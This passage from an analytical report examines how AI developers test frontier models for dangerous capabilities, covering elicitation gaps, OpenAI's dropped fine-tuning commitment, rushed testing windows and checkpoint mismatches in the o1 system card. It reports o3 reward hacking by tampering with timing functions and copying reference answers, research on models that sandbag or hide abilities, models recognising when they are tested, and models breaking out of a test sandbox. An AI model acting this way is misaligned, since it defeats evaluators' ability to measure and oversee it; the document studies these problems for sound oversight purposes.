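Anthropic had acted cautiously with Opus 4, saying that the model might have dangerous biological capabilities. It based its argument for Sonnet 4 on that model being less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman noted that a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. Anthropic had also said of the earlier Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology tests had become so easy that it could no longer rule anything out. For Claude 4, it reported scores below the threshold on those tests and did not repeat the warning.

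Stein-Perlman's review was a little unfair to OpenAI on biology. He wrote that o3 matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests. That is true of virology troubleshooting, where every model beat the average human score of 40%. For the tacit knowledge test and ProtocolQA, whether it is true depends on the baseline, since no version reached the experts' consensus on either. But he was right in his main objection that OpenAI did not publish the indicator scores it had set in advance for o3's biology tests, so nobody outside the company could check whether o3 had stayed below them.

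OpenAI had a better argument on hacking than the review allowed. Its o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges within twelve attempts, compared with the 13% reported earlier for o1. OpenAI credited better use of tools and of long runs for the gains, which suggests that clumsy tool use had held the earlier scores down. But it also ran o3 in two simulated networks, and one of these was deliberately easy. With twelve attempts, o3 could not complete either exercise, even with a rough plan. It succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the code for the solution. An easy test that the model clearly fails is just what the blogger had asked for in biology. (It was not a hopeless failure. In the easier exercise, o4-mini got as far as the final step unaided.)

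Stein-Perlman's other charge was that companies elicit too little. He called his examples cherry-picked, and said public information did not allow a systematic analysis. They are striking all the same:

- On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable with METR's.
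- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%.

Anthropic's case is the most worrying, because the apparent elicitation gap was ten times the difference between two successive models. Some of that gap may come from differences in the setup, but Anthropic did not explain how much. DeepMind's case is partly a matter of definition, since a single-attempt score measures a model's reliability.

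Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, according to Stein-Perlman. Meta reached the right conclusion, but its tests could not support it. Later evidence that a model was harmless therefore does not show that the original testing was adequate.

Outsiders often can't tell which version of a model produced a score. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most evaluation reports omit crucial context, including the level and type of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent company reports with a proposed reporting standard and recommends more openness where the reports lack detail.

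### The promise to test fine-tuned versions

OpenAI had once promised to go further than any of these tests. In its December 2023 framework, it said it would test the "worst known case" in each risk category. This included base models with tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. It would repeat the tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The reasoning training behind o1 was arguably such a breakthrough.

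Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised OpenAI's commitment to test task-specific versions of its models but doubted that the company was keeping it. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argued that only OpenAI had made this commitment, and that public reports gave limited evidence that it had followed through. One commenter, whose team had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled saying then that the work would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. Colleagues had agreed that it would.

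The Financial Times raised the same criticism in April 2025, in a wider report on shortened testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had run tests with fine-tuning only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes Adler as telling the Financial Times that "the public deserves to know" if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment.

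OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for processes such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. The first claim is true but largely irrelevant, because OpenAI had set its own requirement, which was in force when it released o1 and o3-mini. Its reply did not include results from fine-tuned versions of either model, which would have been the easiest way to refute the charge.

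OpenAI then changed the requirement. In the framework dated April 15, 2025, it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it plans to release a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It released o3 the next day. In the o3 system card, OpenAI mentions custom post-training among its elicitation methods, but its example is training a helpful-only model.

| | December 2023 framework | April 2025 framework |
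|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Test versions without safeguards | Test a version with a negligible rate of refusals |
| Fine-tuning for a dangerous field | Promised for each kind of misuse | Given as an example for models with released weights |
| Standard to meet | The worst known case | What the expected adversary could extract, given their level of access |

The new rule is defensible because someone who can only send prompts to o3 cannot retrain it however they like, so a fine-tuned version may overstate what that person could do. OpenAI also counts enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights as changes that can require a new assessment. But someone who stole the weights could retrain the model. Companies also sometimes build specialized versions for their own use, and Adler said they did not seem to be testing those either.

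Fortune (2025) reported that Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was happy overall to see the framework updated. In a post reproduced in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Adler wrote that people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests were needed, and that dropping a promise was better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. He objected that OpenAI should have been clearer about backing off. OpenAI's change log describes the new passage as more detail on its approach to elicitation. That fits the review of twelve companies' frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, which found that revisions had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

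Outside testers could not easily have filled the gap. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said the access it gave evaluators of o3 before release included versions with filters off and helpful-only or base versions. It did not select the option for fine-tuning access.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning study of its open-weight model

In August 2025, OpenAI published the kind of test Adler wanted. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights OpenAI was releasing, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

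OpenAI trained one version only to stop refusing requests, with little loss of general ability. It trained others further in the dangerous field. It then compared these versions with other companies' open-weight models and with a helpful-only o3. OpenAI left out self-improvement, the third category in its framework, because it thought the model was far from the threshold and that a little more training would not change that.

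Further training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that weakness. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not improve results further.

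The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. It also did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the competing models, which could probably also have done better with similar training, so the comparison is conservative.

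Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals on only one of their four main biology tests, and it was not ProtocolQA. If o3 behaved similarly, removing refusals may not explain why its helpful-only version outscored the launch candidate on ProtocolQA. Other differences in training, or chance, could explain the gap.

For the High threshold itself, OpenAI's reasoning comes down to this:

**fine-tuned gpt-oss ≤ helpful-only o3 < High threshold**

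The study tests only the first step. The second comes from OpenAI's April assessment. There, OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of High in biology but reported no results for a version of o3 fine-tuned for biology. By August, OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that category. The open-weight study is the most thorough elicitation effort OpenAI had described in public, but its conclusion about biology still depends on o3's rating being correct. The argument is stronger for hacking, because o3 had clearly failed on the simulated networks.

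METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions about elicitation or further tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. The time limit was a reasonable way to get usable advice before a launch, but it excluded any fix that needed longer.

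### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

The upper limit of gpt-oss's abilities is unknown, so nobody can say how far short of it OpenAI's training fell. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability they have already measured, then testing which methods bring it back.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough. When they had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked. They warned that fine-tuning becomes less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a problem if a model is better at the task than any person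 available to demonstrate it.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Prompting still recovered it on multiple-choice questions, but a coding task required fine-tuning. A tester who used only prompts on the coding task would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct demonstration did. Training also sometimes improved the models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model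 had been hiding anything. This hardly matters for judging whether a model is below a threshold, because the higher score is the relevant one either way.

These experiments may make recovery look easier than it would be with a real model. The researchers hid the abilities with a limited amount of extra training, and a little more training may reverse this more easily than it would draw out a skill that a model had never properly learned to use. The experiments do show that a capable model can look weak even under extensive prompting.

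METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warned that outputs alone might not reveal it. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI named sandbagging as an area for research and proposed that testers either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or use a cautious upper bound on what the model could do. Fine-tuning worked most consistently in the experiments, but OpenAI no longer promised to use it on models whose weights it did not release.

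## What evaluators could do in days or weeks

Fine-tuning a model for a dangerous field is slow and expensive. A developer has to hire outside experts, build specialized data sets and set aside engineers and computing power. Ordinary testing also takes time, and since 2024 people involved in testing OpenAI's models have complained that they got too little time. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That is probably true of some tests, but a short testing period is still a problem when testers have to work out how to get the best from an unfamiliar model.

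### Where the days go

An outside tester usually reaches an unreleased model through an API endpoint, a connection over which software sends requests and receives answers. The tester connects a scaffold, tries a few tasks and fixes any obvious faults. Hacking tests also need a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that the model should not be able to leave. Building one has become harder as models have become better hackers. In July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test and without human direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on July 30 and said it had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems.

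Next come the runs. Kwa and colleagues built a suite of 170 tasks to measure time horizons. Suppose a tester runs each task eight times, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens. That makes 1,360 attempts and 2.72 billion tokens. If the developer caps usage at 500,000 tokens a minute, the runs take almost four days. But testers often have to share a single capped endpoint, Axios found, and if four of them split this cap evenly, the same runs take 15 days. (The size of the suite is real. The other numbers are invented.)

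Someone then has to read the transcripts. At ten minutes each, which is quick for a document that may be dozens of pages long, one person would need about 28 eight-hour days to read all 1,360. A larger team can share the reading, but extra people help less with repairs, because testers often can't see the next fault in a scaffold until they have fixed the last one and rerun the tasks.

Comparisons with people can take even longer, since testers have to find experts, pay them and wait for them to finish. Testers can do much of this before a new model arrives and reuse the results. Once Kwa and colleagues had timed people on their tasks, nobody needed to repeat the timing for each model. But a set of tasks stops being useful when models solve nearly all of it, and replacing it can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version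 of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier AI company dismissed this and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

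Setup and writing up take about as long in a short testing window as in a long one, so a shorter window mostly reduces the time for the work in between. Suppose setup takes three days, one full round of runs takes three and the report takes two. A 15-day window then leaves seven days for elicitation, which here means reading failures, repairing the scaffold and rerunning tasks. Shortening the window by a third, to ten days, leaves only two days for this work, a cut of more than two-thirds. In a one-week window, the tester would have to rush the eight days of basic work to finish it.

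With only days or weeks, evaluators are likely to drop elicitation and human studies first and keep the standard runs, because the code for those already exists. Two cases involving OpenAI's models fit this pattern. OpenAI released o1-preview before its laboratory study was finished. METR tested o3 only with simple scaffolds, although it had seen with o1 how much a better scaffold could matter. METR had earlier hoped to fit proper elicitation into a month.

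### The reports of rushed testing at OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on the testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. Three sources said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new protocol for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date that the company's leaders had chosen. "We basically failed at the process," one person said in the version republished in the Sun Journal. The testing took one week, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

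Those sources were anonymous, but OpenAI conceded part of what they said. A representative of its Preparedness team told the Post that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its whole approach. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* quotes the same person calling this "just not the best way to do it." Windows Central reported that a company spokesperson, Lindsey Held, admitted the launch had been stressful. These statements show that the people responsible for rating GPT-4o were unhappy with how they had to do it, but not that the rating was wrong.

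The Financial Times story of April 2025 that raised the complaint about fine-tuning also reported broader criticisms of OpenAI's testing. It appeared less than a week before OpenAI released o3, and Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025), a blog post, reproduces much of it. Eight people familiar with the testing said it had become less thorough, with too little time and money spent on finding and reducing risks. Staff and outside groups had recently been given "just days" for evaluations, compared with several months before. Some testers of o3 had less than a week.

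The newspaper's sources contrasted this with GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023 after testers had spent six months on it. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. If so, testers working at the same pace would not have found them in two weeks. Testers in 2025 could reasonably hope to find the same problems sooner, because they had task suites, scaffolds and experience that GPT-4's testers lacked. But they also had more to look for. Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, said in a ZDNET article republished as Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) that flaws can appear in more places as AI systems gain access to more data and software tools, and that dealing with them can take significant time and experts from dozens of fields.

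Some retellings overstated the original report. According to the ZDNET article, all eight people said that they themselves had "just days." In the original, the eight said testing had become less thorough, but the newspaper does not say how many of them had personally worked to a short deadline.

All the specific figures about time came from anonymous sources, as did the harshest remarks. Someone who was testing o3 at the time called the hurry "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster." Three people spoke on the record:

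- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said that companies were under pressure to race each other and that no regulation made them tell the public about their models' "scary capabilities."
- Steven Adler criticized the missing fine-tuning results.
- Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

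Kokotajlo and Adler, the on-record critics, had both left OpenAI. Their quoted remarks support the general worry but do not cover how long anyone had to test o3.

OpenAI did not dispute that testing had become shorter, but it disagreed with critics who said this had made the tests worse. It said it had saved time by making its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

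For at least one outside tester and one model, public evidence from the time is enough to show that "just days" was accurate. In February 2025, METR had reported that OpenAI gave it an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release. OpenAI also supplied some context and technical information, according to a copy of METR's post in Longterm Wiki's *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*.

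### METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini

METR had longer with o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI says in the system card that METR's work on the two models spanned 15 days. METR wrote that it had carried out the evaluation in "a relatively short time," according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* describes a three-week evaluation before release. These accounts are compatible if METR got access about three weeks before release and worked on the models for 15 of those days.

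By any of these counts, METR had at least twice as long as the "less than a week" reported by the Financial Times. The newspaper made that claim about only some testers, so METR's longer access does not refute it. OpenAI also gave early access to the US and UK government AI testing institutes, to Apollo Research for deception tests and to Pattern Labs for hacking tests, and they may have had more or less time than METR.

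METR used its time-horizon method to test earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret METR's own results. The 50% time horizon was about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both models did better than any other public model, and better than METR had projected from earlier trends. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's older ones because METR had updated its tasks.

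o3 also cheated. In about 1% of all attempts, METR caught it reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. (The Decoder gives the rate as 1% to 2%.) One task asked the model to make a computation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 tries, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. In another case it found the reference answers in the memory of the running test program and returned them as its own work.

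METR scored successful hacks as zero. This is sensible, but those runs don't show whether o3 could have done the task without hacking. This hardly affects the overall result, since counting the hacked 1% of attempts as successes would raise the average success rate by only one percentage point. It matters much more for the chip task, where METR lost about a fifth of its evidence.

Testers in a hurry can also easily miss cheating this rare. In the invented example of 1,360 attempts, suppose the model cheated in 1% of them, or about 14. A tester with time to read only a random tenth of the transcripts would have roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing no cheating (0.99¹³⁶ ≈ 0.25). A tester who saw none would count any successful hacks as real successes and report a score that was too high. A short testing window can therefore make scores too high or too low, although a score that is too high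 is the less dangerous mistake when a developer wants to show that a model is below a threshold.

METR expected o3 to score higher with more elicitation effort, because it had used only simple scaffolds. But METR did not consider its results a sign that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. Both statements can be true if o3 was far from capable of causing a catastrophe. If more work had doubled o3's time horizon, which would be a large elicitation gap, the model would have succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. That would have been a striking result for early 2025, but three hours is less than half a working day. Nothing suggests that METR's overall judgment of o3 was wrong.

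METR's more basic objection was that testing a model's capabilities before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself." Extra days would not have changed that. According to OpenAI's summary, outside testers can give only limited assurances about a model once it is fully trained. Stronger assurances might require testing during development, testing for sandbagging and accounting for known elicitation gaps. To detect sandbagging reliably, testers would probably need access to the model's internal reasoning.

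### Which tests OpenAI could automate

OpenAI's reply about automation is right about much of its own testing. Many of the results in the o3 system card come from tests that a computer can run overnight. To see whether o3 and o4-mini refused harmful requests, OpenAI sent each model a fixed set of prompts and had an automatic grader check the answers. A person needs to look only at the odd cases. For instance, o4-mini scored 0.93 on extremist propaganda because it handled 28 of the 30 prompts correctly, which left two answers to read.

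Other tests in the same document needed people throughout. To look for weaknesses in how the models handled images, OpenAI gave human testers an interface that showed unlabeled answers from GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini side by side. The testers tried to provoke an unsafe answer and then picked the least safe one. OpenAI also gave them several successive checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini and pooled the results. The exercise is valuable because people can think of attacks that are not yet on any list.

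| Test | What software can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Send the prompts and grade the answers | Write the prompts and check doubtful grades |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) | Replay known ones | Invent new ones |
| Hacking challenges | Run the attempts and check for the hidden string | Build harder challenges when models outgrow the old ones |
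| Time horizons | Run the tasks and fit the curve | Time skilled people on new tasks and repair the scaffold |
| Detection of cheating | Search transcripts and flag suspicious ones | Judge the flagged cases |
| Expert probing | Record and sort the conversations | Question the model and judge whether its help is useful |
| Laboratory studies with novices | Help analyze the results | Recruit people, supervise them and wait for the experiments |

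OpenAI's practice fits this division. OpenAI lists three kinds of help in an account of its work with outside testers: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts who try the model on real tasks from their field. The company would have little reason to pay for expert probing if automated tests could replace it.

Since the Financial Times story, automation has advanced most in reading transcripts. When METR tested GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Automating this stage saves time, since it would otherwise take a small team weeks. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether its results might be misleading, and it expected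 extending the approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

Agents may eventually take over the repairs too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, and that agents now did much of the troubleshooting that internal teams used to do for researchers. But a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. These were research tasks, not safety tests, but repairing a scaffold is similar work. If agents needed that much help in 2026, they can't have replaced many human testers in April 2025.

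Models have become harder to evaluate. Lawrence Chan, who has since left METR, told Axios in July 2026 that models were cheating more and learning to recognize when someone was testing them. Running more automated tests does not help much if the model behaves differently whenever it is tested. Some problems also take time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the examples of long tasks, models with memory and large groups of agents working together. If a task takes an agent a week, a tester with three days cannot finish it, however much computing power is available.

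Automation can explain why OpenAI needed less time to repeat tests it already had. It is a much weaker defense of short windows for outside testers of a new model, who may not have the right tool formats, must work through a capped connection and do their most useful work by hand. The Financial Times story doesn't include OpenAI's figures for how many days automation saved or a list of the tests it sped up. With that information, outsiders could have judged whether OpenAI still needed the time it cut.

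### Other companies and the complaints of 2026

The Washington Post and the Financial Times wrote about OpenAI, but its rivals face similar competitive pressure. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) described how eight companies arranged outside testing, based partly on their survey answers. Three American companies disclosed the longest period of continuous access that any outside tester had before release. It was more than two weeks and at most three for OpenAI's GPT-5, more than three and at most five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five for xAI's Grok 4.

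These are maximums, so other testers of the same models may have had much less time. A company could accurately report three weeks even if some of its testers rightly complained that they had only three days. The xAI figure of five weeks is also hard to use because the company did not name its testers, so nobody can ask them what they did in that time. Google DeepMind did not name its testers individually either. It gave them higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but still capped their usage.

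The UK AI Security Institute says it received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model. It used the snapshot to look for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation, and to check whether the model could tell that it was being tested. The institute does not say how long it had access.

By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they got far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not say which developers had cut the time, so its report isn't evidence against any particular one. Chan thought short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arose because companies let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily. As a result, Chan said, "you have to stay on their good side." A tester who depends on a company's goodwill can't easily demand more time or complain publicly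 about not getting it. This may also be why so much of the testimony about testing time is anonymous.

Evaluators may get no time with a model at all. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to give the UK institute their new models to test (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

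| Model | Who tested | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not specified | Six months, according to anonymous sources | Financial Times, in Goldbach |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Internal | One week | Washington Post, in The Decoder |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | External: METR | Access one week before release | METR |
| o3 (2025) | Some testers, not specified | Less than a week, according to anonymous sources | Financial Times, in Goldbach |
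| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | External: METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | External: unnamed | More than three weeks and up to five, at the longest | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 (2025) | External: unnamed | More than five weeks, at the longest | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 (2025) | External: several groups | More than two weeks and up to three, at the longest | Future of Life Institute |
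| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | External: UK AI Security Institute | Early snapshot one week before release | Future of Life Institute |
| Unnamed models (2026) | External: unnamed | Days instead of weeks, in some cases | Axios |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic models (September 2026) | External: UK AI Security Institute | Reportedly no access | Kelly |

The six months for GPT-4 is far longer than any later figure in the table. Since 2024 the figures have ranged from about a week to more than five weeks, with no clear trend. They also measure different things, such as the length of METR's work in one row and the date of first access in another.

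According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI let selected customers try GPT-5.2 for "several weeks" before its release in December 2025. An executive rejected the idea that the company turned models around in a week. The customers were checking how well the model worked, not how dangerous it was, but a company that can share an unreleased model with customers for several weeks could presumably give safety testers as much time.

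OpenAI has also slowed down for safety reasons. In August 2026 it delayed the release of Astra because of what hackers might do with it. In an account of how it was pacing development, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In 2024, by contrast, anonymous staff described a company that would not move a launch date. But OpenAI was alarmed by Astra, and developers are most likely to allow extra time for models that alarm them. Outside testers are most useful when a harmful model looks harmless to its developer.

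Testing before public release can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished testing GPT-5 only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff, whereas xAI said that all outside tests of Grok 4 came before that point. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued in 2026 that public release was no longer the important barrier, because a clever and misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. METR has moved in a similar direction. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October, and proposes asking whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm.

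On the day OpenAI released o3, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" in response to the race. The simplest way to give testers more time without delaying a launch is to let them start sooner, but then they test a less finished model. METR's results for o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 all came from earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI kept training its models after testers had started.

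## When the tested checkpoint was not the released model

If a developer keeps training a model while outsiders test it, the released model will differ slightly from the one they tested. A conclusion that the model is below a threshold has to allow for that difference. In the invented example of a model that solved 35 of 100 hacking tasks, the developer allowed 2 points for it. Real developers seldom publish such an allowance, and in December 2024 the lack of one led to a public argument about whether OpenAI had tested the version of o1 it released.

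### Why versions differ

Customers use more than a model's weights. *Version Drift*, an essay on evaluation practice, describes what is being tested as a configuration that includes the exact model release, system instructions, tools, generation settings and safety filters. Changing any of these can change a score even if the product's name stays the same.

| Change after testing | What the developer does | Likely effect on a dangerous-ability score |
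|---|---|---|
| Further training | Continues reinforcement learning, or corrects habits such as badly formed tool calls | Usually up, though skills that the new training neglects can get worse |
| Safety training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests | Down for ordinary users, but perhaps hardly at all for someone who gets around the refusals |
| Compression | Stores the weights less precisely, so that the model runs faster and more cheaply | Level or slightly down |
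| System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that precede every conversation | Up or down |
| Tools | Adds browsing, code execution or memory | Up |
| Thinking time | Lets the model reason for longer or shorter before it answers | Up with more time, down with less |

A conclusion that a model is below a capability threshold is in doubt only if the released model is more capable than the tested one. A weaker released model makes the conclusion safer.

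A rise can come from training that sounds trivial. Suppose an agent needs 20 tool calls to finish a task, and one malformed call ruins the attempt. If 95% of its calls are well formed, it gets through all 20 in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its attempts. If a little more training raises that to 99%, it gets through in 82% of them, without having learned anything about hacking. (Many scaffolds let a model retry after a bad call, so the real effect would be smaller.)

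The final version of o1-preview scored 6.5 points higher on ProtocolQA than the near-final version, which suggests that scores can change noticeably between checkpoints. Models also keep changing after release. In the o3 system card of April 2025, OpenAI compared o3 with the latest version of o1, and some of o1's scores differed from its scores the previous December.

| Test | o1 at release, December 2024 | Latest o1, April 2025 |
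|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA), correct answers | 47% | 47% |
| Questions about people (PersonQA), correct answers | 55% | 47% |
| Questions about people (PersonQA), made-up answers | 20% | 16% |
| Harmless requests that the model agreed to answer | 93% | 86% |

The later o1 seems to have been more reluctant to answer. None of these tests measures a dangerous ability, and OpenAI may have adjusted the tests between the two cards. Still, an eight-point drop is more than the slight variation OpenAI told readers to expect.

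A reported score can also change without any change to the model. Fortune (2026) tracked the comparison scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. One figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% in about three hours and rose to 83% the next day, presumably without any retraining of the model. Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, was 98.6% in an advance draft and 99.99% in the published post. OpenAI called such adjustments normal. Comparing two versions of a model therefore requires keeping everything else about the test the same.

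### The argument over o1's system card

OpenAI released o1 and its system card on December 5, 2024. In the card's evaluations, o1 often scored no better than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September.

| Test | o1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 46% | 50% |
| College hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 13% | 25% |
| Professional hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 13% | 16% |
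| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), one attempt | 40.9% | 41.3% |
| Machine-learning contests with at least a bronze medal (MLE-bench), ten attempts | About 24% | 37% |

Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, wrote that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. Patel suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said instead that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well, and that the released o1 should be better. Roon was "not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better."

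Both posts appear in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a long review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He had to rewrite a finished first draft when he learned about the earlier checkpoint. He argued that the system card was supposed to establish whether the released model was dangerous, but described a substantially weaker model under the same name. He also found nothing in the card about o1 pro, a more powerful version that OpenAI was selling alongside o1. On the morning of December 11, he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released models. He had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of December 13.

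In a defense of sorts, Roon had said that OpenAI meant these tests to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off what it can do. That purpose makes the choice of checkpoint harder to excuse, because a company that tests a weak version for an advertisement only undersells its product, while one that does so for a safety certificate may miss dangerous capabilities.

### What OpenAI corrected

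On December 19, OpenAI added a section to the online version of the card naming two checkpoints, a near-final one and the one released on December 5. OpenAI had used the near-final checkpoint for outside red-teaming and for the tests behind its risk ratings, including all those in the comparison with o1-preview above. It had used the released model for its tests of refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias.

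OpenAI also said that the tested checkpoint and the released model shared the same base model, and that the later training had brought "better format following and instruction following." It called these improvements incremental and said it had determined that the earlier results still applied, but it gave no scores to support this.

That description fits badly with OpenAI's explanation of the hacking results, which was largely that o1-preview followed instructions better. OpenAI then improved o1's instruction following and released it without publishing new hacking scores. By OpenAI's reasoning, the released o1 would probably have scored above 13% on the college challenges.

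The comparison with o1-preview was also uneven. According to a note in the card, the o1-preview figures came from the final version that customers had been using, so OpenAI had compared a finished older model with an unfinished new one. Patel's theory about compression may still be partly right, but nothing in the card supports it, and the difference in checkpoints explains the odd results well enough.

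### Three separate charges

Mowshowitz makes three claims that need different evidence: that OpenAI labeled its results unclearly, that it released a model it had not tested, and that it gave o1 the wrong risk rating.

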